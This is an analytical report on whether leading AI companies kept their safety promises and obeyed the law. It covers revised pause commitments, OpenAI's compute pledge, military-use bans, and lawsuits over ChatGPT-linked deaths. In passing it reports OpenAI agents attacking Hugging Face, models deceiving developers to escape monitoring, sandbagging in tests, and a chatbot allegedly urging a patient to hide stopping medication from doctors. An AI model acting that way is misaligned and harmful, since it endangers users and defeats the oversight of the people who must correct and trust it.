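Of the only four companies that appear in both audits, Wang and colleagues ranked OpenAI highest, followed by Anthropic, Google and Meta. The Future of Life Institute put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI but otherwise ranked them in the same order. One possible reason for the difference is that the evidence dates from different periods, and the companies may have changed between the end of 2024 and June 2026.

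The White House commitments included applying AI to society's greatest challenges and educating the public about AI. OpenAI met two of the three indicators for this commitment and Anthropic met none. Without those indicators, Anthropic would have scored 89% and OpenAI 85%, and the ranking would match the Institute's. OpenAI's courses for teachers may be worthwhile, but they have little to do with whether its models are safe.

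The audit of the White House promises was also more lenient, because some of the promises were easy to keep. OpenAI got a point for reporting its model's capabilities, which all 16 companies did, since capabilities help to sell a product. The Institute's reviewers instead judged the companies against what they thought adequate safety would require, including plans that the White House had never asked for. OpenAI had published evidence for most of its promises, but most of them were modest, so it could score 83% on the promises and still get a C from the Institute.

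OpenAI could keep its White House promise by working towards sharing information, without committing to tell anyone when something went wrong. Wang and colleagues' audit gave it full marks for information sharing, partly because it had agreed to let a government institute test its models. But when the Future of Life Institute asked about serious incidents in its 2026 survey, OpenAI said it had no written requirement to notify any outside body, although California law already obliged it to report some such incidents.

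## When companies rewrite their safety promises

The audits compared companies' conduct with the promises in force on a particular date, but the companies keep changing them. Anthropic's online log (Anthropic, 2026) lists four versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, issued between September 2023 and May 2025, and another four issued between February and May 2026. Some retreats are worse than others, though critics tend to call every one a broken promise.

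A company breaks a promise if it fails to do what it said while the promise is still in force. It revises a promise if it changes the terms under a clause that allowed changes. It can also withdraw a promise before the event that would have forced the company to act on it.

Anthropic has broken, loosened and dropped safety commitments. In 2024 it admitted that it had finished a round of safety tests three days late, a trivial breach of its policy. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six through the policy's update process. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to work out tests for its fourth safety level before training models at the third, two months before it activated the third level's safeguards.

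A revision can be unfair even when a clause permits it. A lease may let a landlord change the house rules whenever he likes, but a tenant would still feel cheated if he banned dogs the week after she moved in with her dog.

### When a revision is a betrayal

Four questions help to tell an honest revision from a betrayal:

1. Was the trigger near? An insurer that stops covering floods in a dry year has changed its product, but one that stops while the river is rising has cheated its customers.
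2. Did the company learn something, or did its rivals do something? Finding out that a test doesn't measure danger is a good reason to replace it. A rival's carelessness is a weaker reason, especially if the company foresaw it when it made the promise.
3. Did the company tell the people who relied on the promise? They may include governments, customers and staff who took a job because of it.
4. Is the replacement stricter anywhere? A company that has learned from experience will usually find some of its old rules too loose and others too tight, so a revision that only loosens them looks like a retreat.

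### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) based the first version of its policy on AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. More dangerous models needed stronger protection against misuse and theft. If Anthropic could build models faster than it could protect them, it would "pause the scaling", delay releasing new models, or both. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, treats this as a commitment to pause both development and release.

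Anthropic also wrote in a footnote that other companies' models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It said it might loosen its rules substantially only if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments and making its reasons public as far as possible. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

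Anthropic changed its position on rivals in October 2024, in version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and kept the change in the next two versions. In version 2.2 (2025), the company still promised to pause training if a model needed better security than the company had in place, and to delete the model's weights if no temporary measure worked. But under a footnote, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. Its reasoning was that it would then be adding only a little to the risk. It would also admit how high the overall risk was and press the American government to act.

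Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strongest safeguards are in the second group, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Version | When Anthropic must stop or delay | What changes if a rival is careless |
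|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Whenever its safeguards fall behind its models | Nothing, outside an extreme emergency |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | When a model needs security that Anthropic doesn't yet have | Anthropic may lower the safeguards it requires |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | When it has a significant lead, or when all its close competitors have strong safeguards | Anthropic has no duty to delay unless it is well ahead |

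The duty to delay in version 3.0 applies only to "highly capable" models. Anthropic's working definition is a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, measured at the average pace of 2018 to 2024. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all about to build one. If both rivals can show that they have contained the risk of catastrophe, Anthropic must match them before it goes ahead. If only one can, Anthropic may go ahead without matching either. If Anthropic is well ahead of both, it must wait until it can make a strong case for safety, but this duty lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

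The promise therefore stops applying in a close race against a careless competitor, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. The delay Amodei announced on 30 November was voluntary, whereas pausing had been required in 2023.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argued that one company's pause could make the world less safe. If a careful developer stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

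Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons when it announced the new version. The danger thresholds had turned out to be much vaguer than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory trials took so much time that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. The US government had also become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. One company might be unable to provide some of the protections that the most dangerous models would need. The think tank RAND had described security good enough to stop the world's best-equipped hackers as "currently not possible".

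These are serious reasons, but most of them explain why Anthropic needed new tests and thresholds, not why it gave up the promise to pause. The promise was meant for the case where safeguards were hard to develop. In 2023, Anthropic already expected that the higher levels might require "research or technical breakthroughs", and concluded that it would have to pause if they didn't arrive. The remaining reason is the argument about rivals, which Anthropic had rejected in its first footnote.

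Anthropic may have been right to change its mind. If stopping alone would let less careful companies take the lead, its mistake was making the promise in 2023. But people who believed the promise would still have reason to complain, because Anthropic gained their trust with it and had already considered the argument that later changed its mind.

### Does version 3.0 pass the tests?

The rewrite came before the promise could have forced Anthropic to pause, though probably not long before. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold at which a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It added that ruling out that level of ability with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing that threshold would not by itself have forced a pause, because the old policy required only two things. Anthropic had to make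 a written case that it had dealt with the risk of misalignment, and it had to have third-level security, which it already used for its relevant models. The next threshold, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, required at least fourth-level security, which Anthropic had yet to define.

Anthropic published its reasons for the change on the day the policy took effect and stated plainly what it could no longer promise. People outside the company had no warning, however, and some of them had good reason to care. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's 2023 response to the British government, had called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy. The earlier exception for careless rivals was harder to spot, because version 2.2 put it in a footnote near the end of the main text, while the executive summary still described a commitment not to train or deploy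 dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

Version 3.0 is stricter about disclosure. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and explain why it thinks the benefits justify them. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. An outside reviewer must examine reports on highly capable models if Anthropic has removed important details from the public version. These improvements would make a reckless decision easier to see, but they don't require Anthropic to avoid one.

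Anthropic did not break its promise to pause, but it withdrew that promise, its most important, as the conditions for a pause drew near, and mainly for a reason it had once refused to accept. Its openness about the change and the new reports make this less of a betrayal than quietly deleting the promise would have been. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute was harsher, saying in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* that every laboratory had given in to its incentives and that Anthropic was the most striking case because it had always talked "such a big game about safety".

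A smaller retreat looks worse on the first test. When Anthropic launched the policy in 2023, it said it would write its fourth-level safeguards before it reached the third level. It reached the third level in May 2025, and in February 2026 it still described the higher levels as "largely undefined". Anthropic had dropped the related promise about fourth-level tests only weeks before it would have mattered. Its explanation, that dangerous capabilities don't fall neatly into levels, is a reasonable point about how to organise a policy, but it doesn't explain why the work was unfinished.

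### OpenAI's clause on rivals

Under its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI rated each model's danger after safeguards. It could not release a model that still rated "high", or keep developing one that still rated "critical". *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary written at the time, described the OpenAI and Anthropic documents as "real and costly commitments" and called both promising if the companies honoured them in spirit.

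OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

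This clause is stricter than Anthropic's footnote about careless rivals. It applies only once a rival has released a dangerous system, whereas Anthropic could act if a rival was merely on track to build one. It also requires OpenAI's safeguards to stay more protective than the rival's, but that minimum could be very low. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 60%. OpenAI could drop to 65% and still meet the requirement. The condition about overall risk might not prevent this either, because once one dangerous system is available, a second may seem to add little risk.

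OpenAI also removed persuasion from the dangers that the framework tracks. It said it would handle persuasion through other policies and track only risks that met five criteria, including being measurable and being either instantaneous or irreversible. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause on rivals and of the change to persuasion, which made it voluntary to test models' ability to spread disinformation.

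Other parts of the rewrite were stricter. OpenAI began producing separate reports on whether its safeguards worked, and listed new dangers to study, such as models that deliberately underperform in tests. But it could now proceed if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it didn't specify how sure it had to be. A critic's analysis, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, therefore concluded that the new framework "isn't much of a commitment".

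OpenAI, too, was close to triggering its safety commitments when it rewrote them. Three months later, it released its first product that it treated as "high" risk in biology. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at the "critical" level for cybersecurity. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework again, because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly dated from 2023.

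OpenAI's practice has become stricter since the rewrite, though its timing would normally be suspicious. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now believes in training frontier models without live internet access and demands stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It made these changes after an attack by its own agents, so what it learned from the attack explains them better than anything a rival did.

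### Google DeepMind and Meta

In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind planned to pause further development or release of any model that came close to a dangerous capability before safeguards were ready, or to take other steps to keep the model below the threshold. In February 2025, it added that whether it adopted the framework's measures "may depend on" whether other developers adopted similar ones. Its reason was that some protections do society little good unless everyone uses them. For instance, securing one company's model weights achieves less if thieves can steal an equally dangerous model from another company.

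That argument is sound for theft but weaker for accidents. If DeepMind's model escaped from a test, it could do harm however well other companies guarded theirs. DeepMind applied the condition to its whole framework, which is more than the argument justifies. Later that year it made the framework stricter by extending it to models that manipulate people or resist human control. The Future of Life Institute credits DeepMind with those additions but still wants it to reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments".

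Meta's first framework, from February 2025, already made its safety promise depend on what rivals released. Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached its "critical" threshold, but a model reached it only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and Meta could not reduce the risk. A model would not meet that test if someone else's could already enable the same catastrophe, so the promise would cover less as rivals released more dangerous models. Meta defended this kind of test as a way to focus on the danger that its own models add, and argued that release decisions should also weigh the models' benefits.

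The Institute lists Meta among the four companies that have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, but notes that Meta's newer framework covers loss of control. Meta had less to abandon than Anthropic did, though the words "stop development" alone might suggest otherwise.

### The 20% pledge

OpenAI made one of its most specific promises outside any framework. In July 2023 it announced Sutskever and Leike's team on controlling superintelligence and said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this work over four years. Compute means computing power, which AI researchers need for almost every experiment.

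In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and had never come close to giving it 20%. The New Yorker reported in 2026 that people who had worked on or with the team put its share at 1% to 2% of the company's computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had left, and said it would spread the work across its other research groups.

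These accounts come mostly from unnamed sources. The promise was also less precise than it looked. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and 400 a year later, the 20 units it promised from the original 100 would be only 5% of the new total. If it could also spread those units over four years, it would have to provide five a year, or just over 1% of the new total. On that reading, the figures in The New Yorker would be consistent with the promise.

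Few people would have understood it that way. OpenAI used the announcement to recruit researchers, who could reasonably expect a fifth of the company's machines rather than a hundredth. The refusals also suggest that the team was not getting what its leaders thought OpenAI had promised. OpenAI never published a revised figure, so the defences for revising a promise don't apply. If the reports are accurate, this is the clearest case of a company failing to keep a major safety promise, although nobody can prove it because the wording allows the generous reading.

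### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race with no time for safety. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

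Nobody can show that OpenAI has broken this promise, because OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, but OpenAI could claim to be just as careful or just as close. The clause also describes only a single project pulling ahead, and doesn't cover several companies being nearly level, as they are now.

OpenAI now asks more of its rivals. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, the company declared on 30 November 2026 that it would be better to give up superintelligence than to risk losing control of the future, and called on other leading laboratories to follow the same principle. It wants common thresholds so that careful companies don't suffer commercially, a kind of loss it had promised in 2018 to accept.

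### Bans on military use

OpenAI's usage policy used to forbid "military and warfare" uses of its models. In January 2024 the company deleted those words without announcing the change, which the news site The Intercept noticed. OpenAI said it wanted clearer rules and that the old ban would have blocked useful national-security work, such as defending software against hackers. It kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons. By the end of that year it was working with Anduril, a weapons company, on defences against drones.

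Meta's licence for its Llama models also prohibited military use. In November 2024 Meta made an exception for American government agencies and their contractors, arguing that the success of American open models was in America's interest. After employees protested against a Pentagon contract, Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped both promises in February 2025. Hassabis and a colleague wrote that there was now a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

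Working for an elected government's armed forces isn't necessarily wrong, and many people think refusing would be irresponsible. But the companies do badly on the tests. They withdrew their bans when keeping them would have meant turning away military customers. Google and Meta justified the change largely by pointing to rival countries, and little in the new rules was stricter than in the old ones. Google at least explained itself in public, though that may not have comforted employees who had stayed because of the 2018 promise. OpenAI handled the change worst, because it deleted its ban without announcing it.

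Competition has made it harder for companies to keep their remaining limits. Within hours of the Pentagon cutting off Anthropic for refusing its terms, OpenAI announced that it would supply models for classified networks. Axios reported that OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, while critics believe the agreement could allow surveillance of Americans.

Companies may also be unable to tell whether anyone has crossed the limits they set. According to the Future of Life Institute, Amodei was asked about Claude's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed about 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used Claude, but that its use had not crossed Anthropic's red lines because a human made the final decision.

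### Firm promises and vague ones

The experts who grade companies for the Institute called these changes a "moving goalpost" and argued that they had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Their argument is strongest against the exceptions for rivals. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reserved the right to relax its promises if others did, so a single careless company could release all three from parts of them.

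The best reply is that if companies could never revise their safety policies, they would promise only what they were sure they could do, which is very little in a field that changes this fast. In 2026, instead of withdrawing its promise to pause, Anthropic could have kept it and defined the higher safety levels so loosely that it would never have to pause. Anthropic said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy, and it was right. Outsiders would have had more trouble spotting an empty promise than an honest withdrawal.

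Companies could leave themselves room to change their safety promises but make them easy to tighten and hard to loosen. Anthropic's first policy did something like this by requiring talks with governments and a public explanation before an emergency loosening. A rule could also require a company to announce any loosening six months before it takes effect, or to get the agreement of someone who doesn't profit from it. Anthropic already has such a body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports, but under the version of the policy adopted that February, the board only has to consult the trust before changing the policy itself.

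Companies also get credit for a promise when they make it, years before they have to sacrifice anything to keep it. Governments and commentators praised the first frameworks because they looked like they would require sacrifices. If a company can drop a promise when keeping it would require a sacrifice, they should have given the company less credit at the start.

The promises that replaced the old ones depend on other companies acting too. In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Hassabis said he would support a pause. The Institute found that each would act only if several well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. None had offered to act first or explained what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

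## Whether the companies have broken the law

A court can fine a company that breaks the law, order it to change, or make it pay the people it hurt, while a company that drops a voluntary promise usually risks only criticism. By December 2026 the leading AI companies faced dozens of lawsuits, but most of these are only accusations.

An allegation is a claim nobody has yet proved. An investigation means officials thought a claim was worth checking. A settlement ends a dispute, usually without the company admitting anything, and companies sometimes settle weak claims because a trial would cost more. Only a finding by a judge or jury establishes that a company broke the law, and a higher court may still overturn it. Some cases end without a decision on whether the company broke the law, as Musk's did when the jury found he had sued OpenAI too late.

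### Which laws applied, and when

General consumer, negligence and nuisance laws have applied to the companies from the start. These laws are much older than chatbots, so courts now have to decide how they apply to chatbots.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report certain serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. A developer that ignores its own framework therefore now breaks the law. But it can rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so SB 53 did not stop Anthropic in February 2026 from withdrawing its promise to pause.

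The law's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Losing control of a model counts if someone is killed or injured, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count too. An ordinary break-in by an AI agent may not. That may be one reason California's November lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack relies on older laws and makes no separate claim under SB 53.

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers must document their models and have a policy for obeying copyright law. Those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger. At Anthropic's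 third-quarter rate of revenue, 3% would be about $2 billion.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 isn't in force yet either, so nobody can have broken these laws. SB 53 wasn't in force when OpenAI tested GPT-4o in May 2024, so the testing can't have breached it, however hurried it was. Florida has therefore had to challenge the testing under general law.

### Did OpenAI breach SB 53?

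OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company had launched that it treated as "high" risk in cybersecurity, a step it described as a precaution. Within days the Midas Project, the watchdog that OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, accused the company of violating SB 53, Fortune reported. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against misalignment for a model at that level, and that OpenAI had released this one without them.

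OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only if a model could also work on its own for long periods. It thought that GPT-5.3-Codex could not, though it admitted that it had no definitive test of that ability. It said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

The Midas Project's reading may be the more natural one, but its claim remains an allegation by campaigners. OpenAI benefited here from drafting its own rule badly, which exposes a weakness in SB 53. The state enforces what each company has written, so a company with a precise framework is easier to catch in a violation than one with a vague framework.

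### Florida's case against OpenAI and Altman

Florida sued five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026, in the circuit court of Highlands County. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten counts, all under Florida law:

| Counts | What Florida alleges | Against |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Unfair, unconscionable and deceptive business practices | OpenAI and Altman |
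| 4 | An unfair practice, because ChatGPT collects data from children under 13 without parents' consent | OpenAI and Altman |
| 5–6 | Negligence and gross negligence | OpenAI and Altman |
| 7–8 | A defective product, sold without adequate warnings | OpenAI and Altman |
| 9 | Fraudulent misrepresentation that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers | OpenAI only |
| 10 | Public nuisance | OpenAI and Altman |

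Florida can collect up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer law. A violation counts as wilful even if the company merely should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, so the state could win large penalties without proving that anyone at OpenAI was aware of a danger. The gross negligence count is closer to an accusation of recklessness, since Florida alleges a "conscious disregard" for life and safety.

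Florida blames an "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race and amass large fortunes". Its main example is the launch of GPT-4o. According to the state, OpenAI learned in early 2024 that Google was about to release a new model, and moved its own launch to the day before Google's. The state says OpenAI spent a week on testing that should have taken months, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted longer. It quotes an employee as saying that managers "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

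If Florida can prove this, it will have shown that Altman rejected a precaution in order to beat a rival. For now, the evidence is mostly second-hand. The employee's remark comes from a 2024 news story, and much of the material on Altman's character comes from an April 2026 article in The New Yorker. Florida also alleges that Altman told OpenAI's board in December 2022 that a safety panel had approved features of GPT-4, when the panel had not approved all of them. That is a serious allegation about his honesty, but it concerns a different model.

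The link between the hurried testing and the deaths is weaker still. The team that complained of being "squeezed" assesses catastrophic risks, and the harms Florida describes came mostly from long, intimate conversations. A few more weeks of that team's testing might not have revealed the problem. Florida also quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", but OpenAI was describing an update from late April 2025, which it withdrew within days. Adam Raine, one of the users whose deaths Florida cites, died two weeks before that update.

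OpenAI called ChatGPT a general-purpose tool that hundreds of millions of people use legitimately. Florida's complaint refers to two sets of killings in which the suspects had consulted ChatGPT, and OpenAI said its models had repeatedly urged both men to seek help, according to an Associated Press report carried by Action News Jax.

The first dispute in the case was over which court should hear it. Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* explained that OpenAI moved the case to federal court on 2 July, arguing that the count about children's data depended on a federal privacy law. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reported on 10 September that a federal judge disagreed and sent the case back to the state court.

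On 28 September Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval, and from offering ChatGPT to minors in the state. The state cited OpenAI's own calls for regulation, telling the judge that the company's leaders had "asked the government to tie them to the mast", according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models.

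The request to keep minors off ChatGPT follows naturally from a consumer case. The request about new models is much harder to justify, because it would let a county judge control work done in California on products that no Floridian has used yet. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, published in late October, mentioned the request but no ruling on it. Uthmeier has also been running a criminal investigation since April into ChatGPT's conversations with the man accused of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University.

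Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the lawsuits eight states filed on 14 October share the same lawyers and contain long identical passages. The suits are therefore better understood as one set of allegations filed in eight courts than as the results of eight separate inquiries.

### The wrongful-death suits

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their son Adam killed himself at 16. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide with him for months, helped him plan his death and discouraged him from confiding in his family. That October they added a claim that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its rules on such conversations before he died. They say OpenAI had told its models to refuse to discuss suicide but later told them to keep the conversation going.

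OpenAI denied that it had caused Adam's death. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been suicidal before he used it, and that he had broken the terms of use by getting round its safeguards. The messages directing him to seek help are of limited use to OpenAI's defence, because they also show that its system detected the danger and continued the conversation. If the Raines can prove that OpenAI knowingly loosened the rules, their case will concern a decision by managers as well as a malfunction.

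Many families have since made similar claims. In an October 2026 lawsuit, the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, alleged that he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life 23 days before he did so, and that OpenAI never alerted them, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). Their lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) filed two other suits against OpenAI alongside it.

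In another October case, the parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, say that GPT-4o gave her a 25-day plan for coming off her medication and urged her to hide it from her doctors. She died two days after her last dose. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that her parents point to OpenAI's published rules for its models. Those rules forbid reproducing copyrighted text whatever the user says, but their guidance against regulated medical advice is less binding. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had since discontinued the model.

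The comparison is damaging because it suggests that OpenAI set its strictest limit on copying text, for which it might have to pay publishers. But a ban on copying text is easier to define than a ban on medical advice, and a chatbot that refused to discuss any medicine would fail many people with sensible questions.

The lawsuits over the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, contain the strongest allegation about what OpenAI knew. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed her mother and half-brother at home, and then five students and a teacher at a school. OpenAI's systems had flagged her account for gun violence eight months earlier. The company closed the account, but she opened another. According to WYSO's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), the victims allege that OpenAI's investigators believed the threat was credible and recommended telling the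 police, but that the department responsible for public relations overruled them.

OpenAI says this is false. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said that Chris Lehane, who runs that department, was not involved and that public relations played no part. OpenAI has also asked the court to dismiss the first seven suits, arguing that a court in British Columbia would be a better venue. Unlike in most of the other cases, the company knew about the conversations. It could still have honestly judged that they didn't show an imminent threat. The investigators' written recommendation, if there was one, should settle much of the argument.

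OpenAI has set out its main legal defence in the suits over the Florida State University shooting. It argues that it isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information, and that ChatGPT isn't a product and so can't be a defective one (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The first argument is reasonable for facts that anyone could find in a library, but weaker if a chatbot tailors its answers to a user who has revealed what he plans to do. The second is open to doubt because in May 2025 another federal judge in Florida let product claims over a 14-year-old's suicide go ahead against Character.AI, a chatbot company, and Google, which had licensed its technology. The two companies agreed to settle that case and several others in January 2026, so no jury decided them.

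On 25 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* that the victims' families in the university cases had amended their claims and that OpenAI had again asked the court to dismiss them.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

On 30 September 2026 an official at the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer-protection agency, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry had been under way for weeks. In September 2025 the commission had ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent and xAI, to explain how they protected children who used their chatbots as companions. The commission issued that order for a study and did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

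The Federal Trade Commission usually can't fine a company the first time it deceives the public, but it can obtain an order against the company and seek penalties if the company breaks that order. Facebook, now Meta, agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 over claims that it had violated a privacy order from 2012. An AI company might therefore pay little after a first finding but face large penalties if it later broke the resulting order.

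### Anthropic and the pirated books

The best evidence that an AI company knowingly took a legal shortcut concerns Anthropic. Three authors sued it in 2024 for copying their books to train Claude. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, meaning copyright law allowed it without the authors' permission. He ruled that scanning printed books Anthropic had bought was also fair use. But he held that fair use did not cover the more than seven million pirated copies Anthropic had downloaded to build a permanent library.

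Alsup wrote that Anthropic could have bought the books but "preferred to steal them" to avoid what Dario Amodei had called a "legal/practice/business slog". He was ruling on Anthropic's defence, not giving a final judgment, and a jury was still due to hear the claims over the pirated copies. Anthropic settled before the trial, agreeing to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. It admitted no wrongdoing, and the court gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025.

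The law allows damages of up to $150,000 per book for wilful infringement, so in the worst case Anthropic faced a bill of about $72 billion, enough to destroy the company. It had good reason to settle even if it expected to do much better at trial.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, another judge in the same court ruled for Meta, which had also trained its models on pirated books. He stressed that the authors had made the wrong arguments and that he wasn't declaring Meta's conduct lawful. The law on training remains unsettled, but it was never hard to tell whether the law required companies to buy books rather than download pirated copies.

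### xAI's turbines in Memphis

xAI built its first large data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024, and the local grid couldn't supply enough electricity quickly. The company brought in gas turbines, which emit pollutants that form smog, near mostly Black neighbourhoods that already had poor air. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the civil-rights organisation NAACP, counted as many as 35 turbines on the site in 2025. xAI had no air permit for any of them.

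xAI's supporters relied on an exemption for temporary equipment that stays in one place for less than a year, and the county health department accepted that reading. The NAACP gave notice in June 2025 that it intended to sue under the Clean Air Act. In July the county granted a permit for 15 turbines. The federal Environmental Protection Agency issued a rule in January 2026 that rejected the idea that such turbines escape permits because they are portable. The rule supports the NAACP's interpretation, but it was not a finding against xAI.

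The health department's agreement makes it harder to argue that xAI knew it was breaking the law. xAI's later conduct looks worse, because it already knew about the objection when it again ran turbines without permits, this time in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. In February 2026 the NAACP gave notice of a second suit, over the Southaven turbines.

### Are legal penalties just a business cost?

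| Company | Conduct | Law | Stage | Latest known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Altman | Testing and marketing of ChatGPT | Florida consumer, negligence, product and nuisance law | Allegation | In state court; no ruling reported on the injunction |
| OpenAI | Harm to users in eight other states | State consumer laws | Allegation | Filed in October 2026 |
| OpenAI | Deaths linked to ChatGPT, including Adam Raine's | Negligence and product liability | Allegation | No verdict reported |
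| OpenAI | Agents' attack on Hugging Face | California competition and nuisance law | Allegation | Filed in November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-5.3-Codex | SB 53 | Allegation by campaigners | Not a separate claim in California's lawsuit |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and others | Not made public | Federal consumer law | Investigation | No finding |
| Google | Deaths linked to Character.AI | Negligence and product liability | Settlement | Settled in January 2026 |
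| Anthropic | Downloading pirated books | Copyright | Ruling against its defence, then settlement without admission | $1.5 billion |
| Meta | Training on pirated books | Copyright | Ruling for Meta | Fair use, on the arguments made |
| Meta | Children's safety on its social networks | New Mexico consumer and nuisance law | Finding | $375 million penalty and $567 million order |
| xAI | Unpermitted gas turbines | Clean Air Act | Allegation | Permit for 15 in Memphis; notice of a second suit |

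The one clear finding against a company in the table is New Mexico's against Meta, and it concerns social networks and not AI.

Critics say that companies like these treat penalties as a business cost, as a delivery firm might park illegally every day because the tickets are cheaper than a garage. To prove this, they would need to show that a company expected a penalty and went ahead because breaking the law was still worth it. The closest evidence is Amodei's remark about the "slog". It shows that Anthropic's leaders saw obeying the law as a burden and avoided it, but not that they had worked out what they might have to pay. Anthropic later changed its behaviour and began buying and scanning books before the authors sued.

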